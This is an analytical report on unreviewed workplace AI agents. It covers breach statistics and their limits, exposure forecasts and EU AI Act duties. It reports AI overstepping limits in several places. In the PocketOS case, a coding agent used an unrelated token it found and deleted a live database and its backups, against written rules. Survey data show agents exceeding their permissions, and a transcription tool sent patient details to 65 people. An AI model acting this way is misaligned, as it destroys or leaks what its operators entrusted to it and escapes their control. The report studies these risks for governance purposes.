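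An AI transcription tool at an Ontario hospital, like the document-search systems, was discovered only when its output reached other people. In September 2024, a physician who had left the hospital installed the tool, Otter.ai, and gave it access to a calendar that still contained invitations to the hospital's liver-disease meetings. The physician did not attend, but the tool joined a meeting, transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation. The hospital reported the breach that December, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025).

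Scassa treats the tool as an agent in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* and presumes that one or more recipients of the email alerted the hospital. The case is borderline because the tool may have followed fixed steps instead of choosing its actions, but it did act on its own in a highly regulated setting. If it had sent the notes only to its owner, the hospital might never have found out.

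Front-line staff may be better sources than executives on which tools are in use. Several of the Swedish doctors reported in an anonymous questionnaire that they had programmed their own tools. A hospital director might not have known about them, though the doctors' descriptions don't show whether any of the tools was an agent.

The Australian interviews are therefore good evidence that leaders at these organisations had not noticed unreviewed agents by early 2026, but only weak evidence that there were none. CSIRO's *2026 Frontier AI adoption survey* (2026) extends the questions about shadow AI to other sectors, including health, transport and banking, but it too is recruiting senior leaders. Interviewing developers and administrators, and scanning their computers with their consent, would be a much better test of whether unreviewed agents are present.

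## Breach and incident data: whether missing review leads to harm

Records of breaches like the Ontario hospital's might show whether unreviewed agents do more harm than reviewed ones. In the published figures, incidents involving shadow AI are common at organisations that have had data breaches, and breaches involving shadow AI cost more than average. The figures don't show that a missing review caused the harm, and most of them don't separate agents from chatbots.

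### IBM's breached organisations

The most quoted figures come from IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach Report*. For the 2025 edition, the Ponemon Institute interviewed people at 600 organisations that had recently had a breach, and one in five of these organisations reported a security incident involving shadow AI. Breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at organisations with high levels of shadow AI, $670,000 more than at those with little or none. Only 37% of the organisations had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI.

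Those figures are now out of date. IBM (2026) covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports the results on shadow AI.

| Measure | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a shadow AI incident | 20% | 43% |
| Reported an incident on their own AI models or applications | 13% | 21% |
| Had AI policies in place | 37% | 32% |
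| Average cost of a breach involving shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
| Average cost of all breaches | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |

ComplexDiscovery doesn't update the $670,000 figure, but the averages in the table allow a similar comparison. If the 43% of breaches involving shadow AI averaged $5.39 million and all breaches averaged $4.99 million, the other 57% averaged about $4.69 million. Breaches involving shadow AI cost about $700,000 more than the rest, up from about $240,000 in the 2025 edition. This comparison groups organisations by whether they had an incident, rather than by how much shadow AI they had, as the $670,000 figure does.

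The rise from 20% to 43% is hard to interpret because IBM recruits different organisations each year, and companies may have become better at recognising these incidents as well as having more of them. In the 2025 edition, another 11% were unsure whether they had experienced one.

IBM also overstates the result. It said in a press release that one in five organisations reported a breach "due to shadow AI" (IBM, 2025), but the question in the report was whether the organisation had experienced a security incident "involving" shadow AI. A company could truthfully say yes if criminals got in through a phishing email and it separately caught an employee pasting customer records into a chatbot.

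### Why the sample cannot give the risk of a breach

Every organisation in IBM's study had a breach, so the study can't show whether shadow AI makes one more likely. That would require a comparison group of organisations without a breach. If p is the share of breached organisations that have unreviewed agents and q is the share among the others, the odds ratio is

[p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)].

Suppose 60% of breached organisations have unreviewed agents. If 60% of the others also have them, the agents show no connection with breaches. If only 30% of the others do, the odds of a breach are 3.5 times as high at organisations with unreviewed agents. If 80% of the others do, the odds are lower at organisations that have them. IBM's 43% doesn't show how common unreviewed agents are, because it leaves out organisations whose shadow AI caused no incident. Vanta found shadow AI at 70% of companies,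 so it would be present at most breached companies even if it were harmless.

IBM's 2025 report finds incidents more common with shadow AI (20%) than with approved, or "sanctioned", AI (13%), but it doesn't count the tools in each group. In Reco's telemetry, 80% of AI tools lacked IT oversight, which is four for every tool that had it. If the same ratio held in IBM's organisations, approved tools would have been involved in incidents about 2.6 times as often per tool in the 2025 edition, and about twice as often in the 2026 edition. Approved tools probably have more users and handle more sensitive data, so a higher rate per tool wouldn't show that they are more dangerous. But the raw shares can't show which group is riskier either.

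Sanctioned AI may not have had a security review either. In the 2026 edition, 92% of organisations with an incident on their own AI lacked proper access controls, which a security review would normally check. Presumably, many of those systems had no review, or had one that missed the problem or failed to get it fixed. According to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), 38% required approval before deploying AI, down from 45%. In the 2025 edition, that percentage covered only organisations with an AI policy. If the 2026 figure has the same base, only about 12% of all breached organisations required approval.

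The figures on access controls are the best hint in IBM's data that review could matter. Of the breached organisations, 40% used any access controls on AI models and data. If the other 60% count as lacking them, about 51% of the breached organisations without an incident on their own AI lacked controls, compared with 92% of those with one. The difference is large, but the two questions may have set different standards, and people who have just had an incident are more likely to call their controls inadequate.

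The type of review would matter too. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports similar incident rates for open-source AI and AI from outside vendors, and often traces the causes to connected applications and badly configured cloud services. A vendor questionnaire would miss many of those faults.

### Whether shadow AI makes breaches more expensive

An organisation with a weak security team is likely to have more shadow AI, because nobody looks for it, and more expensive breaches, because the team is slow to contain them. Shadow AI and breach costs would then be correlated even if shadow AI added nothing to the cost of a breach.

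IBM's own figures show how easily this could happen. In the 2025 edition, breaches averaged $5.22 million at organisations with a severe shortage of security skills and $3.65 million at the rest, a gap more than twice as large as the one for shadow AI. Suppose that 69% of organisations with high levels of shadow AI had a severe shortage, against 27% of the others, and that shadow AI had no effect on costs. The averages would be

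0.69 × 5.22 + 0.31 × 3.65 ≈ 4.73 and 0.27 × 5.22 + 0.73 × 3.65 ≈ 4.07,

almost exactly the two figures IBM reported. IBM hasn't published the real overlap, and a difference that large may be unlikely. But even 58% against 38% would account for nearly half of the $670,000.

Causation could also run the other way. Investigators may search more thoroughly after an expensive breach and find shadow AI that would have gone unnoticed after a cheaper one.

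It is still plausible that missing review causes some harm. Breaches involving shadow AI exposed customers' personal data in 65% of cases, against 53% of all breaches, and took six days longer to find and contain. Both differences might well arise because the organisation didn't know about the tool. Yet approval seems to make little difference to the cost once AI is involved. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026) reports an average of $5.33 million for incidents involving organisations' own AI, only $60,000 less than for shadow AI, though some breaches may be in both groups.

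The $670,000 is a difference between two groups of breached companies, so it doesn't show how much a company would save by reviewing its agents. IBM doesn't claim to have measured cause. ComplexDiscovery notes that the study looks at each cost factor in isolation and that its sample doesn't support margins of error.

### The Zenity survey

Unlike IBM's study, the survey in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) is about agents. Zenity paid for the survey and helped write the questions, which 445 IT and security professionals answered in September and November 2025. Agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations, and 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year.

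Neither result separates reviewed agents from unreviewed ones. The survey also found that 54% of organisations had between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, but the published totals would fit an incident rate anywhere from 2% to 87% in that group, so they don't show whether it had more incidents than the rest. The 65% incident share in the Alliance's survey for Token Security has the same limitation.

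The 53% may mainly reflect agents that employers knew about, because an agent can exceed its intended permissions only if someone decided what those were, and an employer can't have decided this for an agent it doesn't know about. If so, the figure suggests that approval often fails to keep agents within their limits, but it is weaker evidence about agents that skipped approval.

Of the respondents, 53% reported a violation, 8% said their agents never exceed permissions, and the remaining 39% gave some other answer, which may have been that they didn't know. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, overstates these results when he calls violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He seems to be counting everyone outside the 8%.

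### Vercel: a tool the company never bought

Individual cases can show what a review would have examined. In spring 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, had a breach that began with an AI product called AI Office Suite. Context.ai, which makes the product, says in its *Security Update* that Vercel was not a customer, but that at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account. According to Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach*, the employee clicked something equivalent to "Allow All".

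Attackers broke into Context.ai and apparently stole the token that gave the product access to the employee's Google account. Trend Micro dates their use of the token to March. TechNadu's *Vercel Data Breach Linked to Context AI Hack Reportedly Exposes Information* quotes a statement in which Vercel confirmed that the attackers took over the account and used it to reach some of Vercel's internal environments.

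Vercel probably hadn't reviewed Context.ai's product, since the two companies had no contract. A reviewer couldn't have predicted the break-in, but would have had good reason to refuse the product such broad access to a work account. Forrester argues that the attackers exploited a "definition gap" rather than a gap in procurement. Its title suggests this is because a service that one employee signs up for isn't a vendor in the usual sense. A faster purchasing review would not have helped, because nobody was buying anything, but a technical rule that made employees ask an administrator before connecting outside apps might have.

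The case is better evidence about unreviewed access than about agents' behaviour. People used a stolen token to carry out the attack, which did not require a harmful action by a model. An approved product with the same access would have exposed Vercel in the same way.

### PocketOS: an approved agent that deleted a database

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* reports that the company had chosen to use Cursor for system tasks and that its founder, Jer Crane, was monitoring the agent at the time. The disruption lasted 30 hours, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026).

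PointGuard AI's *AI Agent Deletes Production Database in Nine Seconds and Apologizes* reports that the agent ran into an obstacle in a test environment and decided to delete a storage volume, using an unrelated access token meant for managing domain names. Railway kept the backups on the same volume, and its programming interface deleted data immediately, although its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway later recovered the data and added the same delay to the interface, according to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*.

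A review limited to how Cursor handles data would have found none of these problems. A review of the whole setup should have caught the backup problem, since keeping backups apart from the original data is basic practice. The token would have been harder to catch because the agent found it by itself, so a reviewer who checked only the permissions PocketOS had assigned to the agent would have missed it. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) blames human design choices, including excessive access and fragile backups. The agent also broke written rules against destructive commands, so a reviewer shouldn't count such rules as a safeguard.

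The PocketOS incident shows that an approved agent can do serious damage, even with the founder watching. It is weaker evidence about reviewed agents, because a founder can approve a tool without a security review. IBM's study might not have counted the incident, since it measures breaches by the records they compromise, and this agent destroyed data without leaking it.

### The missing comparison

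One unapproved tool and one approved agent can't show which kind fails more often. Collecting more cases wouldn't help much by itself. The OECD keeps a public record of AI incidents, including OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), but a list of incidents has no count of the agents that ran without one. The useful figure would be

incident rate = incidents / months of agent use,

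with separate totals for reviewed and unreviewed agents. An agent that ran for three months before its review ended and nine months afterwards would add three months to the unreviewed total and nine to the reviewed one.

Suppose a company records 12 incidents with reviewed agents over a total of 2,400 months of use, and 6 with unreviewed agents over 600 months. The unreviewed agents have twice the monthly incident rate, 1% compared with 0.5%, even though the raw counts make the reviewed agents look twice as dangerous.

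Both the incidents and the agents in that calculation are hard to count. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's, so they may blame an employee for something an unknown agent did. If the company noticed 80% of incidents involving reviewed agents but only 40% of those involving unreviewed ones, the two groups would appear to have the same incident rate even if the true rate for unreviewed agents were twice as high. Undercounting unreviewed agents has the opposite effect. If the company knew of only half of them but learned of every incident involving any of them, it would calculate twice their true incident rate.

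Reviewed agents may also do riskier work, because employers are more willing to connect them to important systems. A fair comparison therefore needs agents with similar access. The simplest way to make one is for a company to review such agents in random order, using the queue that most security teams already have. Apart from the review itself, the agents still waiting would then differ from those already reviewed only by chance.

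Few companies could run such a study alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between monthly incident rates of 0.5% and 1%, it would need about 4,700 months of agent use in each group, or nearly 800 agents per group for six months. If incidents were ten times rarer, it would need ten times as much data. Security vendors that monitor agents for many employers could pool enough data if the employers also recorded when each review ended. An employer worried about leaving a dangerous agent waiting for review could review the riskiest agents first and randomise the rest, but the result would then apply only to the less risky agents.

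## Forecasting agent exposure when many agents are not on any list

To predict harm from an incident rate, forecasters also need to estimate how much agents will do. Few employers have a complete list of their agents, so forecasters work from partial records such as approvals, downloads and payments. From these, they can forecast a wide range for the next few months, but little beyond that. The largest uncertainty is how much each agent does, which hardly anyone publishes.

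### Exposure as a product

Agent exposure is how much agents can affect real systems. A forecaster can estimate it as a product:

exposure = people using agents × agents per person × actions per agent × consequence per action.

Consequence depends on what an agent is allowed to access. An agent that can edit the payroll can do more damage with one action than an agent that can edit only a draft report. A simple measure of consequence is the share of actions that could cause serious damage. If 1,000 people use two agents each, every agent takes 50 actions a day and 1% of those actions could cause serious damage, exposure is 1,000 × 2 × 50 × 0.01 = 1,000 such actions a day.

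A forecast that multiplies the number of agents by the daily actions of each has to use the same definition of an agent for both. Gartner (2026) forecast in July that agents would outnumber salespeople ten to one by 2028. If each of those ten handles only one step of a task, together they may do no more than one larger agent. Multiplying Gartner's ten by the daily actions of a large coding agent could then overstate exposure tenfold.

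Multiplying company-wide averages causes a different error. Suppose a company has 10 developers whose agents take 500 actions a day per person, 10% of them consequential, and 90 office workers whose agents take 10 a day per person, 1% of them consequential. The true total is 10 × 500 × 0.10 + 90 × 10 × 0.01 = 509 consequential actions a day. The averages per person are 59 actions and 1.9%, and multiplying those gives 100 × 59 × 0.019 ≈ 112. This estimate is 78% too low because the people whose agents take the most actions also have the highest share of consequential ones. Calculating exposure for each group separately and then adding the results avoids this error.

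### What a forecast from approvals misses

If a share u of agents is unreviewed, the total number in use is

reviewed agents / (1 − u).

| Unreviewed share | Agents in use for every 1,000 reviewed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1,250 |
| 50% | 2,000 |
| 80% | 5,000 |
| 90% | 10,000 |

A forecast that counts only reviewed agents is 20% too low in the top row and 90% too low in the bottom row. Small errors in u matter most when u is high, since raising it from 80% to 90% doubles the estimated total. The CrowdStrike customer that had listed at most 30% of its agents would need to multiply the number listed by at least 3.3 to estimate its total. Some of the listed agents may not have been reviewed.

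Total exposure depends on how much exposure each agent creates as well as on the number of agents. If half of a company's agents are unreviewed and the forecast leaves them out, the true exposure is 1.25 times the forecast when each unreviewed agent has a quarter of the exposure of a reviewed one, and four times the forecast when each has three times as much. Both cases are plausible, because employers are more willing to connect reviewed agents to important systems, but administrators can give an unreviewed agent more access than most employees have.

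Approvals can also mislead about growth, because they may reflect how many agents the security team can review rather than how many arrive. In the earlier example of a company with 30 new agents and 10 reviews a month, the number of reviewed agents grows from 120 after one year to 240 after two, while the total grows from 360 to 720. A forecast based on approvals is too low by two-thirds but gets the growth rate right. If the company doubles its review capacity at the start of the second year, the reviewed list triples to 360 while the total still only doubles. If arrivals double instead, the list doubles while the total triples.

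### What agents can do: evidence from 177,436 tools

The broadest evidence on the consequence factor comes from Stein, who collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them into perception, reasoning and action tools, and human experts agreed with 81% of its labels. Action tools, which change something outside the agent, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months. Among tools from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%, so hobbyists' projects don't explain the trend.

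Monthly server downloads grew 175-fold, from 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, doubling about every seven and a half weeks. The share of action tools grew only 2.4-fold.

Neither trend measures use at work. Stein had to assume that one installation of a server meant one use of every tool on it. If one server has two tools that read data and another has 20 that click and type, installing each once gives an action share of 20/22, or 91%, even if the agent never clicks or types. Some of the rise from 27% to 65% could therefore come from servers that split actions into many small tools. Downloads also include installations on new virtual machines, so a team that sets up a new machine every day would be counted every day. But they leave out remote servers and the ready-made connectors in chatbots, which office workers are more likely to use. Stein thinks the figures may mostly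 reflect developers' trials.

Software development and other IT tools account for 90% of server downloads. On Smithery, a registry that also counts the use of remote servers, the share is 80%. A forecast for a hospital or an accounting firm shouldn't assume the same growth rate.

The data on consequence are mixed. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run any code, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that can act. A browser tool can reach whatever its user is logged in to, so its consequence depends on the user's accounts, which download records don't include. Stein also counted servers that can make payments, which rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Tools of all kinds rose 36-fold, so this is weak evidence that agents are moving into payments faster than into other work. In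 other high-stakes occupations, tools mostly support less risky subtasks. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

### Records closer to real use

Code repositories record what agents produced as well as what people installed. Canale and Soulis cite a study estimating that 22.2% to 28.7% of 128,018 GitHub projects use coding agents. That is well below the 75% of organisations in Netskope's logs that use Claude Code. The two populations are very different, and an organisation with many projects counts as a user if only one of them uses an agent.

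GitHub's own coding agent reportedly created more than a million pull requests (proposed code changes) in its first five months. In one study, developers eventually merged 83.8% of the pull requests generated with Claude Code. Exposure estimates need counts of actions like these, but these figures come from software projects and don't show how carefully anyone checked the changes.

Model providers' records cover a wider range of work. Stein cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, showing that requests involving tools reached about 15% of tokens by late 2025. Most of OpenRouter's traffic at that time was therefore probably not from agents at work. The figure is a year old and would be a poor estimate for today.

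Sign-in data from the more than 20,000 organisations in Okta's index suggest that when an organisation adopts Claude, most of its staff don't use it in a given month. By June 2026, according to Okta, Anthropic had less than half as many enterprise accounts as Microsoft 365 but less than a tenth as many monthly users. If the ratios were exactly a half and a tenth, the average Anthropic account would have a fifth as many active users as the average Microsoft 365 account. Microsoft 365's total presumably includes people who sign in only for email, so this isn't a comparison of two AI tools.

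Spending is even more uneven. TechInformed reports that, among businesses in Ramp's data that pay for AI, the median spends $12 per employee a month, while the median in the top 1% spends $7,401. If one of 100 equally large firms spent $7,401 per employee and the rest spent $12, that one firm would account for 86% of the spending. The real distribution is less extreme because some firms fall between these two levels, but a forecast of total agent activity still depends heavily on a few businesses.

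### Why the adoption curve cannot be extended

Claude Code spread from under 1% of organisations to 75% in a year, the steepest adoption curve in the evidence. Because a share can't exceed 100%, forecasters often work with the odds, p / (1 − p), where p is the share that has adopted. On the standard S-shaped adoption curve, the odds grow by the same factor each month. Claude Code's odds rose from at most 1/99 to 3, which is at least a 297-fold increase. That is at least eight doublings in 52 weeks, so the odds doubled about every six weeks or faster.

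If that continued for another six months, 98% of organisations would use Claude Code by January 2027. This forecast assumes that every organisation will eventually adopt it, but some have no programmers and others will choose a competitor. If adoption instead levels off at 85%, the same two data points give a forecast of 85%. Two points aren't enough to estimate the ceiling, or to tell whether growth had already slowed before the second one.

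The curve is also a poor measure of depth of use. In the earlier example of 1,000-person organisations, 75% of organisations had a user when about 0.14% of employees used the agent. Reaching 98% would require about 0.39% of employees to use it, so the number of users would nearly triple while the share of organisations with a user rose by less than a third. Once nearly every organisation has a user, that share barely changes, even if the number of users grows a hundredfold.

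Payment data from the same year show how far off an extrapolation can be. Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026) reports that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose from 24.4% to 30.6% in March, its largest monthly rise on record. If the odds of a business paying Anthropic had kept growing at that rate, they would have doubled every 2.2 months, and the share would have reached 68% in August. Ramp reports that it reached 43.8%.

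Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that growth had already slowed in April, when the share rose by 3.8 points to 34.4%. In August it rose by 0.34 points, and at that pace the odds would take about four years to double. Ramp changed its method in June, but that is unlikely to explain a miss of 24 points. The forecast was likely to overshoot because it extrapolated from a record month, which is when an adoption curve attracts the most attention.

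### Netskope's forecast of a plateau

In July 2026 Netskope expected the share of employees who use AI each week to level off in the second half of the year. It expected prompts per organisation to level off too, as agent use reached saturation, but thought coding tools would keep spreading.

Later data support the forecast for users better than the one for volume. The share of businesses in Ramp's data that pay for AI was 56% in July, 55.9% in September (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*) and 56.8% in October. This is only an indirect test, because Ramp counts businesses that pay for AI and Netskope counts people who use it.

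Kharazian reports that AI spending rose by 1.65% in October to a new peak, and token use among a sample of Ramp's customers rose by 37% in four weeks that autumn. Token use can rise without more prompts if each prompt involves longer documents, so Netskope could still be right about prompts. But a 37% rise in token use makes it doubtful that agents' activity has levelled off.

Growth in spending understates growth in use because token prices have fallen. According to Ramp, the effective price of a million tokens fell from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. A business with the same token bill in both months would have bought about 70% more tokens in September.

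Earlier plateaus in the same index didn't last. *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) reported one in June 2025. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported another that November, when 45% of businesses were paying for AI, and suggested that another rapid rise would require a major change, such as better models. Four months later the share was above 50%. The plateau of late 2026 may also end when a new kind of product appears, but forecasters can't predict when that will happen from past adoption data.

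### A model in which agents make more agents

All of these curves measure what people adopt. The growth model from Canale and Soulis also includes the "artefacts" that agents leave behind, such as scripts, automations and MCP servers. Some of these artefacts are agents too.

Let X be the number of unapproved artefacts this month. The organisation or its staff retire a share d of them, which leaves (1 − d)X. A share f of the artefacts are agents, and each of those creates s new artefacts a month, which adds s × f × X. There are also A employees who use unapproved agents, and each creates r artefacts a month, which adds r × A. Next month's number is therefore

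(1 − d + s f) × X + r × A.

If s f is smaller than d, the number levels off at r A / (d − s f), where retirements equal additions. If s f is larger than d, the number grows exponentially, even if no more employees start using agents.

If d = 0.05 and s f = 0.10, which could mean that one artefact in five is an agent and each agent creates a new artefact every two months, the number of artefacts grows by 5% a month even if employees add none. It then doubles in about 14 months. If the organisation raises d to 0.15 and r is 0.5, the number settles at 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 per employee once everyone uses an unapproved agent. That is still ten times the level in the version of the model without agent-made artefacts, so Canale and Soulis conclude that retiring artefacts isn't enough by itself.

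It would be hard to tell early on which of these cases an organisation is in. The table assumes that everyone starts using an agent at once and that no artefacts exist at the start.

| Months | Artefacts per employee, d = 0.05 | Artefacts per employee, d = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| 24 | 22 | 7.1 |
| 36 | 48 | 8.4 |

After six months, the two cases differ by less than the error that many scans would have. After three years, one case has almost six times as many agents as the other. Near the threshold, small changes in s f or d also have a large effect on the level at which the number of agents settles. With s f at 0.10, lowering d from 0.15 to 0.11 raises that level from 10 agents per employee to 50.

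Nobody has measured s. The nearest evidence comes from Stein, who found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. But a person may have asked for each of those servers and used a coding agent to write it. The finding therefore suggests that r is rising, because employees can make tools more easily, but it doesn't show that agents make tools unprompted. The number of distinct MCP servers at Pluto Security's four customers grew by 20% to 26% a month, which doesn't separate r from s either, because employees could have added all of them.

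The model also leaves out limits such as computing budgets, employees' attention and the supply of useful tasks, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. Such limits could greatly change the result. For example, if the rate at which agents create artefacts fell in proportion to the share of useful tasks already covered, then with d = 0.05 and s f starting at 0.10, agent-made artefacts would stop outpacing retirements once half the tasks were covered. The model also counts artefacts rather than exposure, so a forgotten script that never runs counts as much as one that changes customer records every night. The model is useful for identifying what to measure, but not for forecasting exposure.

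### Analysts' forecasts

In August 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. As of early December, nobody seems to have published a count of applications that could test this. A Gartner survey found that only 22% of organisations had successfully scaled AI across several business units or put AI first, but it can't test a forecast about what software vendors sell because it concerns how organisations use AI of all kinds.

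The wording makes the forecast harder to score. The figure is 40% in the press release's headline but "up to 40%" in the body, which any lower number would satisfy. Gartner also warns of "agentwashing", its term for mistaking simple assistants for agents, so a count based on vendors' labels would be too high. Canale and Soulis cite another Gartner forecast that a third of enterprise applications will include agentic AI by 2028. That is a lower share at a later date, so the two forecasts can agree only if they define agents differently or the share falls.

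A fair test of the forecast would use a fixed list of applications from August 2025 and check whether each now has a function that chooses actions in a loop and carries them out. A random sample of about 400 applications would give a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Even if the forecast were correct, many of the agents would be new functions in software that employers had already approved. They might be missing from lists of agents, and some customers would never turn them on.

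In April 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that the average global Fortune 500 company would have more than 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. The 2028 figure is less surprising per person, since 150,000 agents in a company with 100,000 employees would be 1.5 each. The 2025 figure is more doubtful, because Gravitee's survey found an average of 37 agents per organisation in late 2025, and CrowdStrike found more than 500 at one customer.

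A low starting number exaggerates growth. Going from 15 agents to 150,000 in three years means doubling every 2.7 months. If the average company had 150 agents in 2025, most of them unlisted, the same forecast would mean doubling every 3.6 months. Some of the growth that companies report by 2028 could come from finding agents that were already there.

DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026) repeats another Gartner prediction, that companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. The prediction can't be checked yet, and the number of projects could grow rapidly even if it is correct. A company that starts 100 projects and cancels 40 still has 60 more than before. Cancelling an official project may also lead some employees to use their own agents.

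### Setting a range

A forecaster can start with a low and a high value for each factor. The figures below are for an imaginary company with 10,000 employees, and none of them is a measurement.

| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using agents, reviewed or not | 500 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Agents per person | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Actions per agent per day | 20 | 500 | 25 |
| Share of actions that could cause serious damage | 1% | 5% | 5 |

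The lower number of users comes from assuming that a tenth of the company's staff are developers and half of them use an agent. The range for actions is wide because there is little evidence. Cyberhaven recorded an average of 6.45 Claude Code launches per machine per day at heavy-use companies. In a survey of practitioners that Stein cites, 68% typically allowed an agent no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Ten steps per launch would give about 65 actions a day, but a single launch can last for hours and involve hundreds of actions. Kharazian and Stevens found that employees still start most AI use during working hours, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that the average agent runs day and night.

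Multiplying all the low values gives 100 consequential actions a day, and multiplying all the high values gives 150,000. That 1,500-fold range is too wide, because all four factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If each row is a 90% range on a logarithmic scale and the factors are independent, the combined range spans a factor of

exp(√((ln 4)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 25)² + (ln 5)²)) ≈ 55,

or from about 520 to 29,000 consequential actions a day. The factors probably aren't independent, since developers tend to have more agents, busier ones and wider access. Separate ranges for developers, administrators and other staff would deal with much of that problem.

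In this calculation, knowing the exact number of actions per agent would reduce the span from 55-fold to 11-fold, while knowing the exact number of users would reduce it only to 43-fold. A company that wants a better forecast should therefore collect logs of agents' tool calls before it pays for another survey of who uses AI. If it has only a list of approved agents, it should first adjust for the missing ones. Comparing network logs with scans of the same computers would give a rough minimum for how many are missing.

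Past forecasting errors are a better guide to changes over time than how smoothly a curve fits. Someone who expected no growth after November 2025 would have been 5 points too low on overall AI adoption within four months. Someone who extended Anthropic's rise in March 2026 would have been 24 points too high within five months. A forecast for mid-2027 should allow for errors at least that large in both directions and include a separate scenario in which a new product spreads as fast as Claude Code did.

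A single company could also measure s by labelling 200 agent-made or home-made agents and recording what each one creates over three months without a person asking for it. If they created 60 artefacts, s would be 60 / (200 × 3) = 0.10 a month, with a 95% range of roughly 0.07 to 0.13. If a fifth of the company's artefacts were agents, s f would be about 0.02. If the company also retired at least 5% of its artefacts each month, it would be well below the threshold for exponential growth.

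## Safety policies that assume every deployment is known and reviewed

Forecasters can allow for unlisted agents by widening their ranges, but an organisation can't carry out legal or security duties for an agent it doesn't know about. Most laws and security standards depend on such duties, which they assign to a particular organisation for a particular system. The safeguards that developers build into their models apply to many unreviewed agents, but employers' safeguards mostly don't, and there is little good evidence on which remedies would extend them.

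### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses an AI system is its deployer. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

None of this applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments now in force delayed the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems, and set a start date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. Secure Privacy gives hiring tools, credit scoring and access to education as examples of the first group, and medical devices as an example of the second. An agent that edits code or sorts mail will usually belong to neither group.

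The same agent can become high-risk if its user gives it a different job. Suppose that in early 2028 a recruiter uses an agent on a personal account to rank 300 job applications. The agent would be high-risk even if the recruiter checked the ranking by hand, because human involvement doesn't affect the classification under the Commission's draft guidelines, as Arthur Cox summarises them. The employer would have to tell the applicants about the agent and appoint someone to oversee it, but it won't do either if only the recruiter knows the agent is being used.

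Lawyers could dispute whether the employer is the deployer. The Act's definition, in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, covers anyone "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. Ranking applicants is professional, so somebody is the deployer. If that is the employer, it has broken duties it didn't know it had. If the recruiter is the deployer because the employer never authorised the agent, the duties fall on someone with no power to appoint an overseer. Vectra AI's *Shadow AI explained*, a security vendor's guide, treats the employer as the deployer and warns of liability, though it still gives the old starting date.

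The recruiter may also have made the employer a provider. Under Article 25, anyone who changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, which are heavier. The original provider must normally help by supplying documents and technical access, but the amended text from the Council of the EU removes this obligation if the provider has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk. One line in a vendor's terms could therefore leave an employer with a provider's duties and no help from the vendor, before anyone in management knows about the agent.

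Deployers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". When an employee uses a personal account, the employee and the AI provider control the logs, so the employer can comply with the rule and still have no logs to give an investigator.

Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the Council of the EU, the exemption covers a whole type and model, so one early sale can exempt later copies. Coding agents gain major functions every few months, and each large release could end the exemption. An employer can't tell whether an agent is still exempt if it doesn't know about the agent.

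Article 26 doesn't require deployers to keep an inventory of AI systems, although Vectra AI lists one among the Act's requirements and a deployer could hardly meet the article's other duties without one. The AI literacy duty works best for unknown agents, because employers can teach staff about the risks of agents without knowing who runs one. That duty is already in force and isn't limited to high-risk systems. The amended version is undemanding, though, since employers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

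### Critical infrastructure law

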